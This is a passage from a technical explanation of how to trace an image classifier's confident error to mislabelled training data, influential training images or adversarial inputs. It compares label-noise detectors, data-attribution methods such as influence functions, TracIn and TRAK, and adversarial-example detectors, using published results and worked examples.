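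$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( z^{(t)}_{i,\tilde{y}_i} - \max_{c \neq \tilde{y}_i} z^{(t)}_{i,c} \right)$$

where $z^{(t)}_{i,c}$ is the logit of image $i$ for class $c$ at point $t$. For example, a fox labelled "dog" might have margins of −4, −3, −1, 2 and 4 at five points in training, while a real dog has margins of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. By the end, the model confidently calls both of them dogs. The averages are −0.4 and 4.6, so the fox still stands out.

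Scores of this kind can make rare images look mislabelled, since models are often underconfident about rare classes. Chibane and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which one class makes up 10% of the points and each class contains five wrong labels. Without calibration, the ten most suspicious points all came from the rare class. After they calibrated the model on separate data, the top ten included points from both classes. Their larger tests used tables and text, so the size of the effect for images is uncertain. The risk still matters in image selection, where relevant images are usually rare. An analyst who deleted every flagged image could remove many of the few relevant examples the model has to learn from.

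### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared such methods in 17 settings, ten with images and seven with tabular data. Each method ranked the training examples from most to least suspicious. The benchmark then took as many examples from the top of the ranking as there were wrong labels, and measured the share of wrong labels missing from this list. If 20% of the labels were wrong, random picking would miss 80% of them. At this length, the list includes one correctly labelled example for every wrong label it misses, so a miss rate of 25% also means that 25% of the list is false alarms.

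The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed in eight of the image settings. "Random" errors can change a label to any other class, while "paired" errors always change a given class to the same other class. The errors in the last four rows come from real annotators or from web searches and pages. For confident learning, the table shows the best result among three versions that score each image with a model not trained on it.

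| Training labels | Share wrong | Loss at end of training | Average logit margin | Margin of average scores | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13.3 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 20% | 12.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49.3 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, mildest | 9% | 33.9 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 37.4 |
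| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 40% | 15.8 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 16.5 |
| Clothing1M (clothes) | 38% | 32.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
| Food-101N (dishes) | 19% | 43.8 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 44.7 |

Pickler and colleagues propose a new combination, the "margin of average scores". It averages each image's softmax scores over all epochs, takes the logarithms of the averages and computes the margin from those. It had the best or close to the best result in every image setting, so it is a reasonable default when the analyst does not know what kind of errors to expect.

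A list of fixed length could be unfair to confident learning, which chooses how many images to flag. The team therefore repeated the comparison with lists of the length confident learning had chosen, and the new margin score again missed fewer wrong labels. On Food-101N, for example, the version of confident learning described above missed 68% of them, while the margin score missed 40%. The team also tested whether the average logit margin works better when it comes from models that did not train on the image. It worked worse in all ten image settings.

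Even the best method missed a substantial share of human labelling errors. An analyst using the new score on 50,000 images like those in CIFAR-10N, with 9% of labels wrong, would check 4,500 images and still miss about 1,050 wrong labels. Both CIFAR-100 rows have the same number of wrong labels, but the new score missed nearly twice as many when the errors were paired as when they were random, and confident learning missed almost three times as many. Detection gets harder as wrong labels become more consistent with one another, and even in the paired settings 80% of each class's labels were still right.

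### When the model has learned the same mistakes

Detection can fall short when labelling mistakes are systematic, as in the RVL-CDIP dataset. The original release did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote criteria for them. Seven volunteer students then spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages, and the project lead rechecked every label they rejected or could not decide on. On a sample of 1,500 pages, annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

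In the test set of 40,000 pages, the reviewers found 4,317 wrong labels and were unsure about another 402, together 11.8% of the set. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the same pages, using scores from eleven models trained on the original training labels. Depending on the model, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong. Of the pages it flagged, 40% to 57% had labels that the reviewers had judged wrong or were unsure about, but it flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of all such pages. Scores from LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, produced the lowest estimate and caught the smallest share of these pages.

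Larson and Leach attribute this to unspecified category boundaries. The same mistakes recur in the same direction in the training and test sets, so the models learn them as if they were correct and give the wrong labels high scores. This could also explain the result for LayoutLMv3, since a model can gain accuracy on these labels by learning the mistaken convention more thoroughly.

The comparison seems fair even though many of the pages fit none of the 16 categories, so that no model could have named a better one. The reviewers found a replacement category for only 1,166 of the 4,719 pages, and confident learning did little better on those, finding 11–26% of them compared with 10–22% of the rest.

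Still, 35–40% of the 4,719 pages ranked most suspicious had a wrong or unsure label, about three times the rate in a random sample. An analyst can therefore use confident learning to find some wrong labels quickly, but a low estimated error rate is weak evidence that the labels are good.

Human review of a sample can also miss systematic errors. An earlier review of 1,000 training pages per category found that 8.1% had wrong labels, while the full review of the training set found 9.0%. Both figures exclude pages that fit more than one category. Reviewers noticed some patterns only after seeing a great many pages. For example, some press releases were labelled "news article" and more were labelled "presentation". If an analyst finds that a model's confident errors all involve one kind of image, it makes sense to check the label of every training image of that kind, whether or not the detection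 method flagged it.

### Auditing a model that has memorised its labels

Wrong labels are also hard to detect when the analyst has only the finished model and its training data, with no record of the training process. Li and colleagues measure this difficulty with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

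On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the loss on each image detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs. After 40 epochs, when the models reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels, the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.76 for the study's two network designs. Two related scores did about as badly, with all three scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.76. A score based on the pattern of each image's gradient still had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96.

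The gradient for an image gives how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. Once the model has fitted a label, all of these numbers shrink, so their overall size is little help in detecting a wrong label, but their relative sizes are still useful. In each layer, the gradient combines the layer's input, which depends on what the image shows, with an error signal, which depends on the label. The gradient for a cat image labelled "dog" therefore combines the inputs of a cat with the error signal for a dog, and its pattern does not match that of typical cats or typical dogs.

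To isolate the pattern, the method divides the absolute values of the gradient by their sum:

$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y) \rVert_1}$$

where $g_i(y)$ is the gradient of image $i$ when its label is $y$. It then measures how much better this pattern fits class $y$ than any other class:

$$m_i(y) = \cos\bigl(q_i(y), \mu_y\bigr) - \max_{c \neq y} \cos\bigl(q_i(y), \mu_c\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average pattern of the images labelled $c$, and the cosine measures similarity and equals 1 when two patterns are the same. The label-swap rule takes the other class that fits the image best, recomputes the gradient with that class as the label, and flags the image if the fit improves. If the cat image has a value of −0.02 as a "dog" and 0.05 as a "cat", the rule flags it and proposes "cat". The rule requires no threshold, and checking 5,000 images takes less than half a minute on one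 graphics processor.

On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the rule flagged 72% of the wrong labels for ViT-S and 61% for ConvNeXt-T, and 97–98% of its flags were correct. Checking for labels that disagreed with the model's predictions found at most 1% of the wrong ones. However, this advantage matters mainly to analysts who cannot retrain the model. With four additional training runs, confident learning reached an AUC of 0.967 on the same ViT-S data, compared with 0.965 for the label-swap score. The plain loss from a model saved after two epochs did slightly better than both.

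These results need some caution because the paper is labelled a preliminary version, dated November 2026, and the team that designed the method ran all the tests. The image tests also cover only two network designs and at most 101 classes. The rule found a much smaller share of the wrong labels on harder data. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, it found 45% of them for ViT-S and 31% for ConvNeXt-T. Mistakes between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree, were the hardest to find. For ViT-S, it found 28% of those and 54% of the others. On another set, where only 5% of the labels were wrong, it found 24% of the wrong labels for ViT-S and 16% for ConvNeXt-T. The number of flagged labels therefore usually underestimates the number of wrong ones. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the rule flagged 28.9% for ViT-S, but 39.4% were wrong.

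The method can detect some systematic errors. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in certain CIFAR-10 classes to one fixed partner class, the label-swap score had an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.919 for confident learning. But most labels in those classes were still right, and the method depends on this because it computes the average patterns from the given labels. If every car is labelled "animal", cars contribute to the average pattern for "animal", and there are no correctly labelled cars to compare them with. The rule would probably flag few or none of them.

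### From a wrong label to the cause of an error

Finding wrong labels near a confident error is weak evidence that they caused it, because wrong labels are so common. If 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, the 20 training images most similar to the error have an 88% chance of including at least one wrong label, whatever caused the error. On average they will include two, which by the formula above would hardly change the model's answer. The analyst should also count the wrong labels around the control images. Wrong labels become a plausible cause if they are far more common around the errors than around the controls, especially if most of them name the class that the model wrongly chose.

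Even a clear difference from the controls can mislead, because both people and models make more mistakes on images that are hard to recognise. Li and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each image, and used the label of one randomly chosen person. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with only 10% of the right labels. If photographs of foxes at dusk are blurred, annotators may mislabel some of them and the model may misjudge others for the same reason, and correcting the labels would not remove the blur. Controls help with this only if they are about as hard to recognise as the images the model got wrong.

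Training data may still contain wrong labels when a detection method finds none, because the method often misses the labels most able to cause a confident error. It can also miss wrong labels that someone planted deliberately.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the models in 22 settings with noisy labels. Accuracy on new images rose in every setting, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the error rate of ViT-S fell from 27.9% to 10.9%. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points either way, so the flagged labels had clearly caused many errors.

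But these totals do not show which errors the wrong labels caused. To test whether suspect labels caused a particular confident error, the analyst has to correct them, retrain the model several times, and compare the results with those from an equal number of runs on the unchanged labels. With a large model, repeating this for every suspect group of images can take too much computation, so analysts often start with influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training images without retraining.

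## Tracing an error to particular training images

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a particular prediction, and so whether correcting certain labels would have changed the model's decision. The direct test is to retrain the model with those labels corrected. Several methods that need less computation approximate the result from existing models. These approximations are often poor for image models, so they are better for choosing which labels to test than for deciding what caused an error.

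### Retraining with corrected labels

Retraining a model once without a suspect image is weak evidence that the image caused an error, because the result also depends on the random starting weights and the random order of the training images. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. It defines a training example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out.

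Suppose a model scores a photograph of a fox at 0.995 for "blank", and 60% of models trained on the same data would make the same mistake. An analyst who corrects 40 suspect labels and retrains once has a 40% chance of seeing the error disappear even if those labels had no effect. The analyst could instead train ten models on the corrected labels and ten on the unchanged ones, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). If nine of the unchanged runs and only two of the corrected runs make the error, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, but a gap of six to four could easily arise by chance.

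The analyst should also record the logit margin for "fox" in every run, because it can change a lot without changing the decision. Averages alone can mislead. In a simple regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

Correcting labels may also remove the error by improving the model in general, whichever labels the analyst chose. The analyst can test for this by correcting 40 wrong labels elsewhere in the data in a third set of runs, and by checking how often the decisions on control images change.

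Thirty training runs may be practical for testing one group of suspect labels, but testing each of 50,000 training images separately, with ten runs per image, would take 500,000 runs. Analysts therefore need to choose the group with a method that requires less computation.

### Similar images, influence functions and TracIn

The simplest way to estimate which training images contributed to an error is to compare the features that a late layer of the network computes for each image. The analyst finds the training images whose features are most similar to those of the misjudged photograph and reads their labels. This works well for finding near-copies, but similarity does not show whether an image pushed the model towards the error or away from it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) found that rankings based on feature similarity often look convincing but did not meaningfully predict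 the behaviour of retrained models.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training image from the mathematics of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics, where they measure how much a result changes when one data point gets slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

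Here $z$ is a training image with its given label, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the misjudged image with its correct label, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The gradient on the right describes how the training image pulls on the weights. The gradient on the left describes how changes in the weights would affect the loss on the misjudged image. Between them is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a matrix that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is low, moving the weights raises the loss on the other training images only slightly, so a pull in that direction moves the weights further.

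A positive value means that extra weight on the training image would raise the loss on the correct answer, so the image contributes to the error. With $n$ training images, removing this one changes that loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. For a corrected label, the estimate uses the difference between the gradients with the new label and the old one:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx -\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \bigl( \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{corrected}}) - \nabla_\theta L(z) \bigr)$$

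The formulas assume that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a deep network. The Hessian of an incompletely trained network can have negative curvature in some directions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that analysts therefore replace it with the related Gauss–Newton matrix and add a small constant to the diagonal so that it always has an inverse. For a network with ten million weights, this matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries, so software approximates its effect without storing it.

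TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the course of training. One step of plain gradient descent on image $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z)$. The loss on the misjudged image then changes by about $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

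$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}; \theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta_t)$$

The sign runs the opposite way from the influence function's, so a negative total means that training on $z$ contributed to the error.

### A small example

This example uses the fox photograph again, with an invented model that has two classes, two weights and 50,000 training images. At both an early checkpoint and the end of training, the gradient of the photograph's loss is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The final Hessian is diagonal, with entries 0.4 and 0.1.

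| Training image | Label | Early gradient | Final gradient | TracIn | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fox | "blank" (wrong) | (−4, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 5 |
| B: foggy empty frame | "blank" (right) | (0, −3) | (0, −3) | −0.6 | 30 |
| C: fox | "fox" (right) | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | −10 |

For image A, TracIn gives 0.1 × (2 × −4) + 0.1 × (2 × −1) = −1.0, and the influence function gives −(2 × −1) / 0.4 = 5.

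TracIn ranks the mislabelled fox (A) as the largest contributor to the error, because A's gradient was large before the model learned its wrong label. The influence function uses only the final gradients and ranks the empty frame (B) first. B is labelled correctly, but it ranks first because it affects the second weight, where the curvature is low. By both methods, C reduces the error.

Neither ranking measures the effect of correcting a label. At the end of training, the model scores A at 0.9 for "blank". In a two-class model, changing a label reverses the gradient and makes its size proportional to the model's score for the old label, so A's gradient goes from (−1, 0) to (9, 0). By the second formula, correcting A's label would lower the loss on the fox photograph by about 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for removing A and 0.0006 for removing B. An analyst studying label corrections should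 therefore rank images by the effect of correcting their labels.

### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approximate retraining on large networks. It replaces the network with a much simpler model, logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one data point. The output it tracks is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. TRAK assumes that this output changes linearly when the weights move slightly from their final values, so each image's gradient can serve as its list of features. Multiplying the gradients by a random matrix shortens them from millions of numbers to a manageable length while roughly preserving their dot products. The score of training image $i$ is then

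$$\tau_i = \phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

where $\phi$ is a shortened gradient, $\Phi$ stacks those of all the training images, and $p_i$ is the model's score for image $i$'s given label. The matrix in the middle does the same job as the inverse Hessian. A positive score means that the image supports the correct answer.

The last factor is nearly zero for a memorised label, because the model scores that label close to 1. TRAK reduces this problem by averaging over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. A model that never trained on the mislabelled image will usually give the wrong label a low score, which keeps the average of $1 - p_i$ well above zero. TRAK also sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training images.

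### How well the estimates predict retraining

Park and colleagues also introduced a standard way to measure accuracy, the linear datamodeling score. The tester draws $m$ random subsets of the training data, trains models on each subset $S_j$ and records their output $f_j$ on one image. The attribution method predicts that output by adding up the scores of the training images in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the real and predicted outputs:

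$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl( \{f_j\}_{j=1}^{m}, \; \Bigl\{ \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m} \Bigr)$$

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and averaged five models per subset to reduce the differences between seeds. They averaged the correlation over 2,000 test images. TRAK was nearly as accurate as datamodels, the most accurate existing method, which fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of retrained models. On average, TRAK needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Influence functions did significantly worse on neural networks.

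Even a method that matches the best one can still be quite inaccurate. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, trained two networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and tested TRAK and a one-checkpoint version of TracIn on 1,000 others. They also tried giving more weight to gradients from some layers than from others. To learn these weights, they assumed that the training images a method already ranked highest were truly influential, then adjusted the weights to make those images stand out more. This took less than a minute once the gradients were available.

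| Linear datamodeling score | ResNet-18, unweighted | ResNet-18, weighted | ViT-B/16, unweighted | ViT-B/16, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Weighting more than doubled TracIn's score on ResNet-18, but the resulting correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in rank. The learned weights also carry over some biases from the method that produced the original rankings.

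Scores for attribution methods vary a lot with the kind of training. In *Traceprop*, a small study by an independent researcher, Nautiyal (2026) got only 0.029 from TRAK with five checkpoints on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10. On the same two classes, attribution reached 0.26 when only the last layer was trained on top of fixed features, which makes the gradients for each image exact. When a pretrained language model was fine-tuned, no method was distinguishable from noise. Nautiyal's explanation is that such a model relies on features it already has and depends very little on any single new example. If the same is true of image-selection models built by fine-tuning, attribution may reveal little about which fine-tuning images caused an error.

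The training settings matter too. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow an image's effect through every later step of training. To measure the true effect, they left one image out of one step, repeated the remaining steps exactly as before, and recorded the change in loss on another image. This test excludes differences between random seeds, so it should be easier than predicting a fresh training run. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits using AdamW, the usual optimiser for modern networks, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, so the team derived a version that follows AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects.

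| Network | Learning rate | Estimate follows AdamW | Estimate assumes plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Fully connected | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |

Accounting for the optimiser used in training improved the estimates in every case, but the learning rate made a bigger difference. These methods treat the effect of each training step as linear. The resulting errors grow with the size of the steps and accumulate over the steps after an image is used, so estimates are better when the learning rate is low and for images used late in training. An analyst can check what learning rate a model was trained with before deciding how far to trust the scores.

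*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that TRAK can put training images in substantially the wrong order but still separates highly influential images from weakly influential ones. Most of the error comes from the linear approximation and from compressing the gradients. The main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many deep networks. Still, they support treating the top of a TRAK ranking as a shortlist and ignoring the exact order within it.

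### From high influence to cause

A mislabelled image near the top of such a shortlist probably didn't cause the error by itself, because one label among many thousands rarely decides a prediction. In the worked example, the fox photograph has a loss of about 5.3 and would need a loss below 0.69 for "fox" to win. Correcting image A's label lowers the loss by 0.001, so if the effects simply added up, it would take about 4,600 such corrections to change the decision.

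Tong and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the largest influence of any one training example shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Memorised labels are the likely exception. If the misjudged photograph is a near-copy of a mislabelled training image, that image alone might cause the error. The main proofs don't cover networks with more weights than training images, which are the networks most able to memorise single labels.

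A group of training images can determine a prediction even when each image has little influence on its own. If a training set contains 50 nearly identical photographs of foxes in fog, all labelled "blank", a model that averages over their labels will give a new one a score of about 1.00 for "blank". Correcting all 50 labels removes the error, but correcting just one lowers the score only to 0.98. An analyst who tested the labels one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of them contributed to the error.

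Adding up individual scores is an unreliable way to find such groups. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can change the weights substantially, whereas the standard formula is accurate only for small changes. Their second-order term accounts for larger changes and brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. For a deep network, it is safer to choose the group by what the images have in common, such as fog or a particular camera, and retrain with all of the group's wrong labels corrected.

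Another approach, described in Zhang, Zhu and Wright's *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (2018), starts with a few examples whose labels experts have verified. An algorithm looks for the smallest change to the training labels that would make a retrained model classify these trusted examples correctly, and experts then check the proposed changes. Because the trusted labels are separate from the training labels, this can expose systematic mistakes that look consistent within the training data. In the case of the roadside cameras, a few photographs of cars with the verified label "no animal" could help the algorithm find the car photographs that were mislabelled. The published version uses kernel models, which are simpler than deep networks and whose training always reaches a single best solution. An analyst might be able to apply it to features taken from a deep network, but would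 then be debugging a substitute for the real model.

The experts' check is essential because changing enough labels can reverse almost any prediction, including one unrelated to labelling mistakes. High influence doesn't show that a label is wrong either. In the example, the empty frame B had the highest influence, and its label was right.

Some images also have high influence on nearly every prediction. Koh and Liang note that training examples with a high loss get more influence, and mislabelled images often have a high loss. In Nautiyal's tests, ranking images by their influence on themselves was no better for finding wrong labels than ranking them by gradient size. The analyst should therefore compute the same scores for the control images. If a mislabelled photograph ranks equally high for errors and controls, its rank is not evidence linking it to the errors.

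### Without the training data

All of these methods need the training images, and TracIn also needs checkpoints from the training run. An analyst who bought a model or downloaded its weights may have neither. The best option is then to send the developer the misjudged images with verified labels and ask for an attribution or, preferably, a retraining test. Developers can prepare for such requests by using Nautiyal's software, which saves a compressed gradient for each example during training so that they can answer later questions without processing the whole training set again. It added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a language model with one billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Its exact method does not work for networks with batch normalisation, a technique common in image models that makes each image's gradient depend on the other images in its batch.

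If the developer has named the public datasets used to train the model, the analyst can search them for near-copies of the misjudged image and check their labels. A mislabelled near-copy is a good lead, though the developer may have corrected or removed it before training.

To narrow the possibilities further, the analyst could collect 50 new pictures of foxes in fog and verify their labels. If the model confidently calls nearly all of them blank, a memorised label on one training image is an unlikely cause. If it fails only on the original photograph and slightly cropped or compressed copies, a memorised label becomes more plausible. Neither result establishes that the training labels were wrong, because a model can also fail on foxes in fog if it trained on very few of them. A heat map does not help with this because it describes the photograph's pixels, not the training data.

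An analyst who can update the weights may be able to repair the error by fine-tuning the model on correctly labelled photographs of foxes in fog. But this could work whether the original training set had wrong labels for such photographs or too few of them, so the analyst can't identify the cause from a successful repair. Until someone with the training data runs the retraining test, the analyst should record mislabelled training data as a possible but untested cause.

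## Adversarial inputs and the limits of detecting them

A model with sound training labels and preprocessing can still make a confident error if someone has altered the image to deceive it. Developers of detectors for such images often report catching more than 90% of them. But ordinary mistakes show most of the same signs, and attacks are probably rare in most image collections, so a detector's alarm alone is seldom enough to show that someone tampered with an image.

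### Intent and effect

An input is adversarial only if someone intends it to mislead the model and it affects the model's decision. A raindrop on the lens can affect the decision, but it isn't adversarial because nobody intended it to mislead the model. If the model still judges a doctored photograph correctly, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) calls the photograph a failed adversarial example.

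Researchers need a definition they can compute, so they usually leave intent out. Let $g(x)$ be the model's decision on an image $x$ that it judges correctly, and let $x'$ be the altered image. The alteration is adversarial if

$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \leq \epsilon$$

where $\Delta$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, chosen to approximate what a person would overlook. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$, the first condition becomes $g(x') = t$.

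Several norms can measure the size of $\Delta$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 2 levels. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, however large each change is.

An attacker can use a visible patch, such as a printed sticker, to change one region of an image as much as necessary instead of faintly changing the whole image. People can usually see the patch but may take it for a logo or a label. If the patch was already in the scene when the picture was taken, nobody has edited the file.

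The formula does not depend on who made the change or why, so saving a photograph at a lower quality could satisfy both conditions by accident. Showing that a small alteration caused an error therefore does not show that anyone intended the error.

### Coordinated changes and random noise

Tiny changes to each pixel can overturn a high score if they all lower it. Take a simplified model whose logit margin is a weighted sum of the 691,200 numbers that the SpeciesNet classifier receives, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.002 or −0.002, and a photograph of a deer has a margin of 5. Suppose someone shifts every number by one level in 255, which is too little to see, in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each shift removes only 0.000008, but together they remove 691,200 × 0.002 / 255, or about 5.4, so "deer" is no longer the top class.

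Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so most of the effect cancels. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, and that square root is about 831. The margin then moves by roughly 831 × 0.002 / 255, or 0.0065. Noise ten times larger would typically move it by 0.065, which is still far too little to matter.

Real networks show a similar gap, though they are not weighted sums. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and found images whose classification a small coordinated change could flip. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each image at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of that change. In the aeroplane-and-cat task, which they describe as broadly representative, a small attack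 could change the decision for most images, but even the largest random perturbations, which left the aeroplane barely recognisable to a person, mostly failed to change it.

They also proved a version of this result for two classes spread evenly over overlapping balls of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, with centres $2s$ apart. When $n$ is large, most points lie about $s$ from the boundary between the classes. The probability that random noise of length up to $\delta$ leaves a point misclassified is at most

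$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{s}{1+\delta}\right)^2\right)^{n/2}$$

When $s = 0.05$ and the noise is at most 50 times that length, the limit is about 2 in a billion for a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 196,608 values.

A check that only adds random noise therefore misses this weakness, because a model can give the same answer on thousands of noisy copies of an image even when a specific, invisible change would alter that answer. Random noise may also fail to expose an attack that has already happened. If the attacker in the deer example had used shifts twice as large, "deer" would trail by about 5.8, and noise of the same size would almost never restore it.

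Training on noisy images is not a dependable remedy either. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the networks' susceptibility and made them much less accurate. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that with computer-drawn curves, training with noise cut the effectiveness of attacks by about 90%. But they had 66 million images with perfectly accurate labels, which few developers of image-selection models can match.

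### Decisions that change after mild processing

A coordinated adversarial pattern depends on exact pixel values, so mildly blurring or recompressing the image may disrupt it while leaving a fox recognisable. If the model's decision then changes, that might be a sign of an attack.

Xu and colleagues' method, feature squeezing, compares the model's softmax scores for an image with its scores for simplified copies. For ImageNet they made three copies: one with fewer colour levels, one with median smoothing (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours) and one with a filter that averages similar regions. For each copy, the method adds up the absolute differences in score across all classes, giving a total from 0 to 2. It flags the image if the largest of the three totals exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the unaltered images in half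 of their data exceeded it.

On the other half, the method detected 85.9% of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 8.3% of the unaltered images. It detected only 43% of attacks that used the fast gradient sign method, an early and simple attack, and 64% of those that used a repeated version of it, compared with 79–100% for the others. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks made changes too large for the filters to remove. Allowing fewer false alarms also lowers detection. On CIFAR-10, reducing the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 1.3% cut detection from 84.5% to 61.9%.

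Detection rates also vary widely in more recent tests. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), feature squeezing detected 93% of the images from one attack and 57% from another. The study's new detector found 96–98% of the images from the same attacks.

A second method of this kind did worse when another team tested it on different attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports 98.9% detection with 0.9% false alarms against one well-known attack. In *AdvCheck* (2023), Chen, Jin and colleagues tested the method against eight other attacks on an ImageNet model, and it caught between 34% and 94% of the altered images, with 4% false alarms. The results do not conflict, because the attacks differed, but an analyst investigating an error does not know which attack, if any, to expect.

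Mild processing also changes decisions on unaltered images. In Xu and colleagues' tests, light median smoothing lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 69.7% to 65.4%.

Mirroring an image tends to change a model's scores more when its decision is wrong, even without an attack. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compared the softmax scores of a photograph with those of its mirror image. On ImageNet, the difference separated correct decisions from attacked images with an AUC of 0.966, and from ordinary errors with an AUC of 0.823. The scores usually change less for ordinary errors than for attacked images, so a very large difference is some evidence of an attack. A moderate difference mainly suggests that the decision is wrong, which the analyst already knows.

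### Disagreement between models

An alteration tuned to fool one model may not fool another. If a second model handles the image correctly, the analyst might suspect that the first model was the target.

Disagreement between two models does not by itself show that an input was adversarial, because a second model will disagree with the first on any error they do not share. Suppose an analyst gives a second model 200 images that the first got confidently wrong for reasons other than an attack, and the second model judges 120 of them correctly. The models then disagree on at least 60% of these errors. This figure depends heavily on the choice of second model, so a detection rate measured with one pair of models is a poor guide to another pair. To interpret disagreement, the analyst has to know how often the same two models disagree on errors that were not caused by attacks.

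Agreement between models does not rule out an attack either. Xu and colleagues note that alterations made for one network can also fool others, and some unaltered images fool many models at once.

### Unusual internal activations

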